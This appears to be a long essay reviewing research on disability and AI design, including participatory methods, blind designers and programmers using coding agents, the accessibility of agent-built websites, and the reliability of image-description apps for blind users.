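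One response is to credit people by name, which can mean quite different things. *Hand to Mouth*, a 2026 paper on virtual and augmented reality, grew out of work with two disabled artists and activists. Christian Bayerlein is a co-author, so he can object to a sentence before it appears. Eric Desrosiers does not take part in academic discussion, and the paper acknowledges him by name as someone without whom it would not exist. That is honest about where the ideas came from, but credit alone would not give Desrosiers a veto.

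For *Anticipate and Adjust* (2022), Mack, McDonnell and colleagues interviewed 17 accessibility experts in the United States and Canada, including community organisers from outside universities. They later sent each interviewee a draft of the paper, a summary of the findings and all their own quotes, and let them choose to appear under a real name or a pseudonym. Reviewing the draft gives people a chance to correct misreadings before publication, although the researchers still decide what to do about complaints. The choice of name matters because a disabled worker who criticises her employer may badly need a pseudonym.

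Those interviews were about how to make a study accessible. The experts said this work begins with the choice of method and continues through the writing. They tried to anticipate people's needs in communication, materials, space and time, and changed the plan when it didn't suit somebody. *Anticipate and Adjust* also collects examples from earlier studies. One team working with autistic people left eight seconds for thinking. Another spread its discussions over several sessions for participants with mental health conditions and cognitive disabilities. Because many professional design tools are inaccessible, some researchers had participants make prototypes from foam, Lego or Play-Doh.

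Courses on research methods tend to assume that only the participants might be disabled. When disabled people run the study, their own access arrangements sometimes improve it. Chua, a researcher who uses captions, let interviewees read the transcript as it appeared and amend their answers on the spot, so Chua's captions also gave participants a way to dispute the record. Jain and Potluri found that official accommodations did not help deaf or blind students get a chance to speak at meetings. They passed round a pillow, which people could see or feel, to show whose turn it was.

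Sometimes no arrangement suits everyone. Kasnitz was presenting to about thirty people on Zoom when a Deaf woman asked them all to turn off their cameras, because the faces distracted her from her interpreters. Kasnitz refused because she needed to see her revoicer and to tell from the audience's expressions whether they understood her. The woman thanked her for explaining, but still had to put up with the distraction.

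### What a positionality statement should disclose

Positionality is a researcher's social position, experience and interests as they bear on the research. Many papers now include a short statement of it. *Cripping AI*, by Tang and colleagues, has one after its conclusion. The paper's three cases concern deaf people, blind people and people who stutter. The last author, Shaomei Wu, has lived experience of stuttering. None of the four authors is a signer, though the first has basic knowledge of sign language. None identifies as deaf or blind, although the paper criticises AI developers for relying on hearing interpreters and sighted describers.

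This helps a reader see which claims to check, though it doesn't make the two cases wrong. *Cripping AI* objects to gloves that translate sign language from the shape of the hand, because signers also use their faces and the rest of their bodies. Any sign language linguist can confirm that, so it hardly matters that the authors are not deaf. The paper also recommends that developers give priority to systems that directly benefit deaf communities or help hearing people learn to sign. That is a judgement about what deaf people need most, and the authors depend for it on what deaf people have told them or written. In the stuttering case, the team included people who stutter, and they guided the choice of what speech to record.

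Other parts of the statement are weaker. It begins by saying that the authors' identities and experiences deeply influenced the framework, but gives no example. It describes years of research with deaf and blind people without saying whether any of them read these two cases before publication, which would be more useful to know than the authors' own hearing and eyesight. It says that the framework builds on the authors' earlier projects, but could have added that three of the four authors list an affiliation with AImpower.org, the nonprofit that carried out the stuttering work the paper presents as good practice. This isn't hidden, since the affiliations are on the first page and the case names the organisation. But interests are also part of positionality, and authors tend to remember them less readily than their identities.

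A researcher's statement about their own position can also point to a weakness in the analysis. *Coder first, advocate second, college student third* (2026) studies blind computing students through liminality, or being in between. Its authors, who describe themselves as "(non)disabled, Latina/white women in computing", say that they discussed their own feelings of in-betweenness and not belonging in academic computing. A sceptical reader can then ask whether the students described this feeling or whether the authors recognised it in them because they knew it so well.

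### When the statement becomes a ritual

Positionality statements can easily turn into a formality. Authors list their race, gender and country in a sentence or two, reviewers see that the paragraph is there, and the analysis is the same as it would have been without it. At worst, the statement serves as an apology in advance, making critics of the paper seem to have overlooked its authors' humility.

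A reader can test a statement by asking whether the rest of the paper would read differently without it. Removing "Our team includes disabled and non-disabled researchers" would change little. Removing the passage about the typing-speed example could lead a reader to mistake the interviewer's idea for the participants'. By this test, the admission in *Cripping AI* that none of its authors uses sign language is worth including, but the sentence about deep influence is not.

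Even a good positionality statement usually comes too late to change the design. Boyd could have added a frank paragraph about her years as a behaviour therapist to a study of sayWAT, and the device would still have alerted people that their voices were flat. Asking the autistic adults first would have helped far more. Journals would probably do more good by asking authors to say who had been able to contradict them than by requiring a statement.

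### Pressure to disclose a disability

Non-disabled researchers risk little by disclosing that they are not disabled, but disabled researchers who disclose may get the kind of response that Williams's examiners gave. Botha (2021), in *Academic, Activist, or Advocate?*, observes that autism research has focused heavily on including autistic people and given very little attention to whether the field is hospitable to them. Bennett, whose blindness is obvious, avoids demonstrations at many conferences because people steer her towards devices for blind people, ask for her opinion and sometimes tell her she is wrong.

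If positionality statements became compulsory, readers would take a researcher who didn't mention her epilepsy for an outsider, and might discount what she wrote about it. She would have to choose between keeping her epilepsy private and being treated as an authority on it.

Disclosure can also turn into a credential that somebody else has to approve. Hofmann once felt "too able" to call herself disabled, and was relieved when Bennett told her that she was, because Bennett was blind and so seemed an authority. She now thinks her relief was partly ableist, and that she is the final authority on her identity. A field that gave more weight to papers by disabled authors would sooner or later want proof, which Hofmann, who has no diagnosis, has already had to deal with at her university's housing office.

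Hofmann et al. say they do not condone disclosure without consent, but they argue that secrecy has drawbacks, because most accommodations involve other people and cannot really be confidential. They propose that people with less to lose share the risk. One year, a group of Kasnitz's non-disabled colleagues wrote in the accommodation box on an anthropology conference form that they would need a revoicer when they met her, so that the request came from them as well as from her.

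A team can disclose collectively in a written statement. *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* says that "at least one" of its authors identifies as neurodivergent and gives no further detail. Tang and colleagues mention "complex relations to multiple disabled identities". Wording like this protects people, though less well on a team of two, and it leaves readers unable to tell whose experience shaped which part of the work.

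Authors can explain most of what readers need to know about their role in a study without disclosing anyone's medical history. They can say what they were unable to judge for themselves, who checked it, who paid for the work and what happened when a participant disagreed. Journals could reasonably ask every author for this information and let authors choose whether to mention a disability.

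## What does it take for disabled people to lead technical design?

Disabled people can take part in a technical project in many ways, but most of these ways leave the main decisions to somebody else. Suppose a company is developing a phone app that reads medicine labels aloud, and a blind woman wants to influence it. The table shows how much she could do in each of five positions.

| Her position | What she can change | What she cannot change |
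|---|---|---|
| Data source | Her photographs, tilted and blurred as they are, become part of what the AI model learns from. | She has no say in what the app reads out. |
| Tester | She can report that the app announces her prescription to the whole bus. | The developers decide whether to fix this. |
| Co-designer | She can ask for vibration or an earpiece before anyone has written the code. | A manager can drop her idea when money runs short. |
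| Author or engineer | She can write the feature herself, or object to a false claim in the published account. | She cannot launch the app or stop the launch. |
| Holder of the budget and the final decision | She can cancel the app and pay pharmacies to supply talking labels. | She still has to obey the law and find the money. |

A disabled person's title doesn't settle how much control she has over a design. If a company promises not to launch until blind testers can tell two pill bottles apart using its product, those testers have more power than a co-designer whose workshop notes nobody reads. People who supply data also have more power when their community runs the collection, as people who stutter have done with recordings of their speech. A better guide is what happens when she says no. A tester's objection goes on a list, while a budget holder's objection stops the project. An engineer's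 falls somewhere in between, depending on her manager, which matters for disabled staff at AI companies.

### Doing it alone, or deciding how

Builders of assistive technology have usually aimed at independence. A 1988 US law defined such technology as tools that "increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities", and researchers counted a device as a success if it let someone finish a task without help. In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, Bennett, Brady and Branham (2018) offered interdependence as a complement to this goal, an idea they took from disability studies and disability justice activists. A designer who adopts this frame looks at the relations among people, tools and surroundings, notices that help goes in several directions, credits what disabled people contribute, and questions the ranking of people by ability.

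John Lee Clark, a deafblind writer whom Hamraie quotes, went to the grocery store with an assistant who expected him to hand her a list. Instead he led the way to the shelves and consulted her when he had a question, as he might consult a device in his pocket. An engineer aiming for independence would probably see the assistant as the problem and build a machine to replace her. But Clark thinks she is far more intelligent than any machine, provided she stops presuming that she knows best. A designer could help with that, perhaps by giving him a quicker way to question her by touch.

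Non-disabled customers get help too, but nobody remarks on it. NC State's *Designing for Interdependence* (2021) recounts an example that the artist and activist Sunaura Taylor gives in the film *Examined Life*. A barista puts the lid and sleeve on every customer's cup, but when Taylor asks for a different kind of help, her request stands out.

The contrast between interdependence and independence is less sharp than it looks. Yildiz and Gerling (2026) point out in *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI* that the Independent Living Movement understood independence as having control over one's life and the support to exercise it, not as doing everything alone. Rehabilitation professionals tended to define it as washing and dressing oneself. Yildiz and Gerling reviewed 70 accessibility papers that use the idea of interdependence, and found that many don't define it and often set it against independence.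 Bennett and colleagues had described the two as compatible, and their own approach as "one possible orientation to, not a prescription for" research.

Some disabled people distrust the idea of mutual support because it can make very different situations sound alike. A coffee drinker relies on a barista for a minute and can go elsewhere tomorrow, but somebody who relies on a carer to get out of bed may have to get up when the carer's shift starts. Yildiz and Gerling cite studies of care collectives in which giving and receiving care was messy and unequal, and warn that talk of mutual support can hide this.

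In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, which draws on the same 90 papers as their *Three Praxes Framework*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) want designers to replace the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" A wheelchair user may find that operating a gadget takes more effort than it saves and prefer a carer to do the job. She is in charge if she chose the carer and can change her mind, but not if her insurer will pay only for the gadget, even though she would then do the job alone. This seems the most useful version of the idea, because designers can check whether a user has that choice.

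### Five blind and low-vision designers and a coding agent

In *Bespoke Visual Assistance*, Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues (2026) tried handing over a large part of the design to blind and low-vision people. They built ProgramAT, a phone app that lets a blind person describe a camera tool in ordinary language, get a working version and ask for changes. Five blind and low-vision people, all co-authors of the paper, used it: a doctoral student in computer science, another in informatics, an instructor in assistive technology, an accessibility engineer and a software engineer. They were 25 to 42 years old and comfortable with technology, though the instructor is not a programmer by trade. The two students used an early version for a month and helped improve it, then all five used the later version for a month. Each agreed to make at least four tools per phase, and together they made 37 tools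 and revised them 68 times.

To make a tool, a designer dictated or typed a request. One of Google's Gemini models used the request to fill in a form and prompted the designer for any missing details. GitHub Copilot, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits programs from written instructions), then wrote the program. The phone sent camera images to a server, which ran the new tool and returned speech, tones or vibration. If the tool did the wrong thing, the designer described the problem in a sentence or two and Copilot rewrote the code.

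The tools also relied on AI models, which the research team specified in its instructions to Copilot. YOLO11, a fast recognition model, was for common objects, and YOLO-World was for rarer ones. Google's Cloud Vision read printed text, and Gemini handled anything that needed a description or a judgement. In "live" mode, the app sent Gemini the same question every five seconds so that the user didn't have to keep asking.

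The designers began with practical needs, such as finding the right sauce in a kitchen or reading the name on a door. All five wanted a tool that would find their Uber, and two tried to build one. Later they became more adventurous. The software engineer made a mail sorter, a makeup checker and a sock matcher. The accessibility engineer's last tool checked chess moves. The informatics student wanted to find a plush dog called Waffle, but ProgramAT couldn't learn a personal object from photographs, so he included ChatGPT's description of the dog in his request.

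The computer science student's favourite tool began as one that read out the on-screen text in videos. It read too little, then too much, and after five revisions he told Copilot to start again with a tool that described only the speaker's hand movements. That version worked. He said he could have asked a sighted person about gestures, but realistically he was never going to. The informatics student valued his car finder for a similar reason. His kitchen-scale reader also worked, but he could buy a talking scale for $20 or $30, and nobody sells a car finder.

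Seehorn and colleagues sort the failures by cause. Some tools needed something ProgramAT couldn't do. The software engineer wanted help walking in a straight line, which meant comparing each image with the first one, but the server deleted every image after use to protect privacy. Other tools failed because of the underlying model. Gemini could tell whether a door's hinges were visible but not reliably which way the door would open, and the instructor's Braille translator made up a translation.

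The third cause was conflicting instructions. The instructor asked for a tool that would describe food on a plate by clock positions, such as potatoes at six o'clock. But the research team had given Copilot a standing rule to use only clock directions from nine to three, because in navigation the lower positions are behind the user. So the tool could not describe the near half of his plate. In another case, the accessibility engineer asked for a faster car finder, and Copilot replaced Gemini with a quicker model that was much worse at finding cars. Misread instructions were less common. The lead author reviewed the code with help from another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that Copilot's first attempt had recorded the designer's wishes correctly for all but five tools.

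Most of the useful tools came from repeated trial and error. None of the informatics student's five tools in the first month met his expectations, and he says he learned from the scale reader not to expect a perfect result from one request. The software engineer's mail sorter improved after she read its code and found that it had never sent Gemini her criteria for which mail was worth opening. Someone who couldn't read code would have had trouble finding that out.

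### Whether that counts as leadership

Seehorn and colleagues say they chose co-design because the lead author is not blind or low-vision. One of the two joint supervisors, Venkatesh Potluri, is a blind researcher, so not everyone in charge of the study was sighted. But team members' diagnoses are a poor guide to who made which decisions.

The five designers chose the tools and judged whether they worked. They also changed the app, which gained a "live" mode because the informatics student had tried something similar with ChatGPT and grown tired of repeating his question. As authors, they could object to how the paper describes them. But the study was about camera tools from the start, and the quota, the rule about deleting images and the standing instructions to Copilot came with the app. The lead author and one colleague analysed the interviews. The US National Science Foundation and a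 Google research award funded the work.

The restriction to cameras probably matters more than the lead author's eyesight, because starting with a camera assumes that the difficulty is missing visual information. The computer science student built a tool to help him vacuum, then found that feeling the floor with his hand was quicker than aiming a phone and waiting. He still thought the exercise was worthwhile because it made him question habits he had stopped noticing. But if he had decided that the best design was a vacuum cleaner with a different brush, he could not have built it with ProgramAT. The five participants led the design of the tools and had a smaller share in running the study, which is still much more than most participants get.

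### Blind programmers at work

ProgramAT lets somebody who isn't a programmer do an engineer's work for an afternoon. Blind people who already program for a living use similar tools under more pressure. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, most in 2024 and the rest in early 2025. One used to spend a day going through a thousand lines of code character by character to find an error. When he pasted the code into ChatGPT, it pointed to missing parentheses on line 998. Another, who called AI "the colleague that doesn't get annoyed at me", used it to work out what was missing from a screen design, so that he could criticise the design in a review meeting without asking a colleague to describe everything.

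The same people worried about errors they couldn't see. A sighted programmer can check an AI's description of a diagram at a glance, but a blind programmer may have to ask a sighted colleague, which is what she was using the AI to avoid. Cha and colleagues call this the "verification catch-22". Some accepted the risk of errors, and others used AI only for low-stakes work. Copilot also beeped at every suggestion by default and then talked over the screen reader.

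Employers also created obstacles. Eight of the interviewees had worked under a ban on generative AI, and five of those said they used it secretly because they would otherwise have been slower than their colleagues. One company built its own version of ChatGPT for staff, but it was inaccessible to a blind employee.

In *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied more advanced assistants, which can edit several files and correct their own errors. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program and letting the AI write it.) They gave 16 screen-reader users a tutorial in GitHub Copilot and a programming task, asked them to use it in their ordinary work for two weeks, and then interviewed them again. The participants could do more than before, including work on visual interfaces, and they preferred the more automated features. These favorable findings may call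 for some caution, since four of the five researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The participants also had trouble telling the assistant exactly what they wanted, reviewing what it had done, and keeping track of several windows and of whether it had finished.

AI now writes much more of the code than it did when Cha and colleagues did their interviews, and it makes fewer mistakes. This leaves the programmer to review the code, which is slow with a screen reader because it presents one line after another. A blind engineer can therefore lose control of a program she is nominally in charge of, unless the people who build the coding assistant give her a good way to inspect its changes. The ProgramAT designers partly solved this problem by first trying a tool on things they already knew. The software engineer, for example, tested her mail sorter on a few letters whose contents she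 had already checked before she trusted it with the rest.

### Do coding agents build accessible websites?

Most people who use coding agents are not blind and will not think to ask for accessibility. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests what the agents build without that request. Three agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) built 90 websites using four AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each site was a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal with charts, and the prompts described the features without mentioning accessibility. Software then clicked through every site as a visitor would, while three automatic checkers looked for breaches of the standard web accessibility guidelines.

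Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test, but none was fully accessible. On average, about 80 elements per site broke a guideline. All 90 had text with too little contrast against its background. Most of the meal planners had form fields without a proper label, so a screen-reader user would hear that there was a box to fill in but not what to put in it. The agents often mentioned accessibility while planning or reasoning, but none ran a check for it.

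Huq and colleagues then repeated 24 of the builds with a "Skill", a file of instructions and scripts that an agent can consult. A general accessibility Skill raised the average score from 88 to 92 out of 100. A second Skill, aimed at contrast, cut the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4%. Neither made any site fully accessible. The general Skill also broke features, lowering the average score for working features from 97 to 78. This is a serious loss, since a blind visitor gains little from a well-labelled button that does nothing. The contrast Skill did much less damage.

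Three blind testers tried one site of each kind, with and without the general Skill. In the nine comparisons, they found fewer problems with the Skill in five, the same number in three and more in one. These testers had the second position in the table at the start of this section, because they were paid $60 each to report problems with sites that were already finished.

A perfect score is a harsh standard, and Huq and colleagues did not have human developers build the same sites for comparison. They cite earlier research in which AI-written code was slightly more accessible than people's. One of the programmers whom Cha and colleagues interviewed thought that AI knew more about accessibility than most sighted developers, many of whom know nothing about it. He may be right. But the test shows that, at least with the models tested, accessibility doesn't follow automatically from working software,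 so somebody has to make it a condition of finishing. Agent makers could run an accessibility check by default, so users wouldn't need to know that such checks exist.

### Whom do five skilled volunteers speak for?

Seehorn and colleagues recruited experienced people so that they could attribute a tool's failures to the AI rather than to the user's inexperience. They don't claim that their five participants represent everybody, and many blind people have never heard of GitHub. Participants in the larger studies were mostly men, including 34 of the 39 professionals whom Cha and colleagues interviewed and 14 of the 16 participants in the Copilot study.

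Whether a small group is enough depends on the question. Five people can show that somebody wants a car finder, but not how many people do. A transport authority choosing between better bus-stop signs and better station announcements should ask many more people, including those who don't own a smartphone. The sighted engineers who usually make such choices are unrepresentative too. That is a reason to involve more people, but it doesn't mean that any one disabled volunteer speaks for the rest.

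The instructor's light detector illustrates the difficulty. An existing app, Seeing AI, tells blind people how bright a room is, but only with tones. These suited him, but they are useless to someone who is also deaf, so he made a version that produces words, which a Braille display can show. It was a thoughtful idea that a sighted designer would probably have missed. But he is not deafblind, and only a deafblind person could say whether the tool works well in practice.

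The five disagreed about whether less technical people could do the same, and this has not been tested. The informatics student wanted to give ProgramAT to his "average Jill and Joe friends" and see what they made from one paragraph. The computer science student expected less technical users to get stuck when a revision failed and to settle for tools that only partly worked.

### When disabled people want different things

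The general Skill in Huq and colleagues' test sometimes led agents to give a button a longer hidden label than the one on the screen. The longer label may help a blind visitor, whose screen reader speaks it. But it can shut out somebody who can't use her hands and controls the computer by voice, because she says the words she sees and the computer matches her speech against the hidden label. Even without a Skill, one agent built a button that showed the site's name, "Epoch", but had the hidden label "Go to course catalog". Starting the hidden label with the visible words is a decent compromise here, but a team that consulted only blind people might never have learned that it needed one.

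Hamraie describes a harder case, an online dance party that disabled artists and researchers held on Zoom in 2020. Blind guests needed descriptions of what was on the screen, but if these were typed in the chat box, screen readers reading them out would talk over the music. The organisers set up a second call, on which volunteers described the dancing aloud in shifts. Deaf guests had captions and a sign language interpreter. All this took planning and a lot of unpaid work. It was possible partly because the organisers could arrange the event as they liked, whereas a blind person testing Zoom could only have reported that the chat box was a problem.

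Personal tools avoid many of these conflicts. If the instructor wants words from his light detector and somebody else wants tones, each can have their own version. But people have to share a website, a bus or a budget, so someone has to choose. Even when disabled people lead, they still need a procedure for choosing, such as asking who loses from each option and letting those people respond before the decision is final.

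Disabled people also disagree with crip theorists. Hamraie holds that "not everything made by a disabled person is crip technoscience", because crip technoscience requires a commitment to resisting normality. One of the programmers in Cha and colleagues' study had lost contracts many times after telling clients that he was visually impaired. He now uses AI to format his code as a sighted developer would, so that nobody guesses. A theorist could fairly call this compulsory able-bodiedness, but he is the one who loses work if clients find out. If disabled people are really to lead design, they will sometimes make choices that the theory doesn't recommend.

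### Whose job is it?

Admirers of self-building can overlook the work it takes. Before AI tools, many of the professionals whom Cha and colleagues interviewed wrote their own fixes for inaccessible software, often unpaid and outside working hours. This is access labour, the work disabled people do to obtain and maintain access. AI made it quicker, and several said they were glad of that. But one feared that developers would stop labelling buttons, trusting AI to identify them for blind users, and so "externalize" the cost of using their products. Jang and colleagues similarly warn that design goals that put too much stress on independence can privatise access labour.

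The list of ProgramAT tools gives some support to this fear. Several of them, including the readers for a washing machine's dial, a radio's screen and a microwave's buttons, exist because a manufacturer didn't make something readable without sight. All five designers wanted the Uber finder, which Uber could build once for everybody, since it already knows which car it has sent and where. Instead, two blind people each spent time building their own.

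Each tool also needs somebody to maintain it. ProgramAT depends on servers, paid access to AI models and Copilot subscriptions. The study paid for these, but many blind people could not afford them. More than a fifth of the 37 tools duplicated another designer's tool. The computer science student complained about the repeated effort, and the software engineer suggested that ten people could share her mail sorter and improve it together. Seehorn and colleagues recommend shared tools and smaller models that run on the phone, which would lower the cost but still leave users doing the maintenance.

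Building one's own tool, such as a Waffle finder, suits needs that are personal or that a company would never find worth meeting. It is a poor substitute for a company's own fix when that company created a barrier that stops thousands of people. A home-made tool may then be most useful as evidence that a fix is possible and as a rough guide to how it should behave. The company could hire the person who built it, and would then have to decide whether she can block a release that breaks the tool.

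## How does a crip approach differ from making AI accessible?

Developers who want to make an AI system accessible usually collect more data from disabled people, ask some of them to test the system, and measure how much worse it works for them than for everybody else. In *Cripping AI*, Tang and colleagues welcome this work, but they say that by then somebody has already decided what the system is for, how to label its data and which answers are right, and that hardly anyone asks who made those decisions. They use "cripping AI" to mean reopening those decisions.

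### Three assumptions and three tenets

Tang and colleagues find three assumptions in AI projects, including projects meant to help disabled people, and propose three tenets that roughly answer them.

Many developers assume that disability is a medical deficit. They sort people by diagnosis, or build software to train people not to stutter. The tenet that responds to this assumption, "expose disability politics", means examining how a system's design makes certain people count as disabled. For example, if a camera app works only with sharp, well-centred pictures, a blind user's blurred or off-centre picture counts as bad, and she seems to be at fault.

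Developers also tend to treat able-bodied people as the authority, for example by having sighted people write descriptions for blind users or hearing interpreters supply the model for sign language software. Tang and colleagues want them to "honor cripistemologies", the knowledge that comes from living with a disability. Many navigation aids, for example, guide blind pedestrians through the widest open space because their designers think of objects as obstacles. But people who use white canes rely on objects to work out where they are, so they may be worse off in an empty square.

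The remaining assumption is that disabled people are passive recipients who supply data at the beginning or comments at the end. The answer is to "respect crip labor", meaning access labour. Designers should find out how much of this work their system leaves to disabled users, and treat it as a contribution.

Disability scholars had already applied most of these ideas to ramps and wheelchairs. *Cripping AI* adds an account of where they apply in developing an AI system, which is easiest to follow through a single case.

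### An AI that describes images to blind people

Apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI describe the photographs that blind people take, using vision-language models, which are AI systems that take in a picture and write about it. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use these tools for *It's trained by non-disabled people*. One respondent's app had mistaken a tin of pears for peaches. The respondent's husband is very allergic to peaches, so the opposite mistake could have put him in danger.

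The table covers such a system from its goal to its use. The alternatives come partly from *Cripping AI* and partly from researchers who use other terms for their work.

| Stage | Usual choice | Crip alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tell the user what a sighted person would see. | Help her finish a task, building on what she already does by touch, by ear or by asking people. |
| Photographs | Prefer clear pictures, and coach blind people to take them. | Expect tilted and blurred pictures, and make the model cope. |
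| Labels | Sighted crowdworkers write whatever captions they think fit. | Blind people say what a label has to contain. |
| Output | One fluent description. | Several accounts, with their disagreements left in. |
| Evaluation | Compare the wording with a reference caption. | Check the facts she needs for the task she is doing. |
| Use | The job ends when the description arrives. | She can check it, question it and correct it. |

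Blind people want different things from a description at different times, so the usual goal is less neutral than it sounds. About two-thirds of the survey's respondents said they would mostly or always use AI alone to read a food label or identify an unknown item at home, but only 37% said the same about checking for allergens. More than half leaned towards a sighted person for finding a product in a shop, since a sighted person can often guess which aisle to try. More than half preferred AI when they wanted privacy, as some felt embarrassed to discuss personal matters with a human helper.

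Tang and colleagues suggest that developers could also turn away from vision, for example by building tools with which blind people make their own audio and tactile charts. Such tools would be valuable to a blind analyst, but they would not tell anyone what is in a tin, so they are better seen as an addition to image description than as a replacement.

### Photographs that people can read and models can't

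Two-thirds of the respondents who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a description. The apps try to coach them, with mixed success. Seeing AI announces which edges of a document the camera has found, but the user has to work out which way to move and how far. Be My AI may report that a picture is unclear, but one respondent wanted it to explain how to fix it too, because for many people blind since birth, "how to deal with photos completely escapes us".

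Researchers have often set aside blurred or badly framed pictures, but Garg and colleagues focused their test on them. They started from 23,431 photographs in VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people, and selected those of household products that sighted people could still identify. This gave them 729 clear photographs and 1,130 that were blurred, rotated or badly framed.

GPT-4.1, the best of the four models tested, described 98.5% of the products correctly in the clear photographs and 74.9% in the flawed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.7% to 71.7%. Two models with downloadable weights did much worse, with Llama 3.2 falling from 86.1% to 44.1% and Molmo from 86.8% to 36.1%. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. All four models failed on a blurred photograph of a box of the cold medicine Mucinex, which was turned on its side with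 half of the "M" out of the frame. Three of them got it right when the camera had moved just enough to show the whole letter.

The models missed information that was in the photographs, so the photographer is only partly to blame. That holds for the photographs that Garg and colleagues kept, but an earlier study they cite found only 46% of 265 VizWiz pictures of medicine packaging legible. No model can read a dose that the camera didn't capture, so coaching is still useful. Companies have since replaced these models, and the gap may now be smaller.

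### Labels, descriptions and scores

Five crowdworkers, people paid by the task online, had captioned each VizWiz photograph, but their captions varied in detail and did not always identify the product correctly. Blind respondents wanted specific details, such as the colour name of a lipstick or whether a package of meat held pork chops or neck bones. So four of the researchers spent more than three months relabelling the photographs by product, brand and variety, and a second researcher checked each label.

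The whole team was sighted. Blind people influenced what the labels should contain, and sighted people read the packages. This division of work is sensible, because the person who looks at a picture need not be the one who decides what to look for, but it left a gap. Respondents also wanted expiry dates and ingredients, but the researchers left these out because they could not read them reliably in the photographs. The ingredients may matter more than the brand to the man with the allergy.

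A model normally gives one description in a confident tone. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried showing users where models disagree. They ran three models three times each on the same picture. Fifteen blind people examined nine pictures: three with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with a merged description and a summary of agreements and disagreements. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable.

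Participants flagged about 0.5 claims per picture with the single description, 2.2 with the list and 2.6 with the merged version. False alarms rose from 5 to 13, but fell from a fifth to about a ninth of everything flagged. Participants' rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Fourteen of the fifteen preferred seeing the variations.

The test somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult pictures and nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one does. Participants relied on inconsistency for nearly everything they flagged, so they would probably have missed a mistake that all three models shared. With an easy picture, the extra text might take longer to read without helping.

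Tang and colleagues would welcome strong opinions from machines as well as disagreement between them. They recall that the deafblind writer John Lee Clark once had an opinionated interpreter who was not a professional. Clark thought him the best he had worked with, because his descriptions were so direct that Clark could judge for himself what was going on in the room. That kind of interpreting suits a party, but most people would prefer someone who just reads out the label on a medicine bottle.

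Evaluation has the same problem as labelling. Common automatic scores measure how closely a caption's wording matches a reference, so a caption with "peaches" in place of "pears" can lose very few points if the rest of the sentence is right. Garg and colleagues instead checked 7,436 captions by hand and marked any that missed the product, brand or variety as wrong.

Even counting errors can miss what matters to the user. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study, started each description at 3 points and took off one for each invented detail. In its example from an aeroplane, a description with the wrong seat number scores 2, and one that also gets the colour of a suitcase wrong scores 1, though neither would help a passenger find her seat. The researchers added a second round of scoring closer to users' practical needs. Tang and colleagues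 recommend going further and judging a system by whole tasks, such as whether a blind person found the photograph she was looking for.

### The work that starts when the description arrives

For *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind people and studied the logs of a blind member of their team. He wanted to learn the parts of a roof before he spoke to a repairer, so he asked ChatGPT what they were called, then how they fitted together. He told it to forget one that he didn't need, and tested his understanding by comparing the eaves to the edge of a hat. This took several rounds, but anybody learning about roofs would have to do something similar.

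His experience with a radiator was worse. He asked Be My AI to describe the control panel, switched buttons on and off, and reworded his questions to see whether the answers stayed consistent. These tests didn't expose the app's mistakes. When he later checked with his partner, he found that it had reported things that weren't there, including a green power button when no light was on.

Blind people have many ways of checking what an AI tells them. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people about theirs. One shakes tins, because beans and corn sound different. When an AI told another that a package might be an ice cream bar, they could feel corn on the cob through the cellophane. A school employee asked Be My AI for the extension number on the office phone, dialled it to check, and reached the school counsellor.

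These checks work best when the user already has some idea of the answer. *More Than Just Access* (2026), another interview study, points out that AI descriptions are least trustworthy when the user has no other way to check them, which is often why the user asked for one. Cha and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that blind people decide whether to check an answer based partly on how much is at stake and how believable it sounds. In an experiment cited by Garg and colleagues, blind people caught only half of an AI's mistakes about common foods. More than half of the survey's respondents said they rarely or never had a sighted person check what an AI told them about a product.

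A better design could make some of this checking easier. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper about blind people who make 3D models, describes ImageExplorer, a tool that lets users explore an image by touch in several layers. Blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they used it than when they read captions.

Correcting the AI is also work, and it doesn't always succeed. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees sent Be My AI a photograph taken on a nature trail, and it called their white cane a hiking pole. It repeated the mistake when asked directly whether the object might be a white cane. According to sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, models recognise everyday objects more readily than the equipment blind people use, and most have trouble reading Braille from a photograph. Another interviewee refused to treat feedback as a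 favour, because it meant finding the right form and getting out a Bluetooth keyboard, and thought companies that wanted it should pay for an interview.

AI also removes some access labour. One participant in *Everyday Uncertainty* said that Be My AI had drastically reduced how often he called a volunteer. Another used her phone to get a description of a painting when colleagues and friends were discussing the faces in it, which let her join the conversation. To know whether a product saves its users effort, a developer would have to measure both the work it removes and the work it adds, including retaking photographs and checking answers. Nearly half of the survey's respondents said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a product, and most needed two or three photographs.

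### What it costs to teach the model yourself

When a general model works badly for someone, a common remedy is personalisation, in which the user supplies samples and the system adapts to them. A person whose speech the software fails to recognise records a set of phrases. A blind person photographs her belongings so that her phone can find them later, and Seeing AI now has a mode for this. Tang and colleagues accept that personalisation improves performance, but worry that relying on it heavily makes disabled users responsible for repairing the system and distracts developers from more basic repairs.

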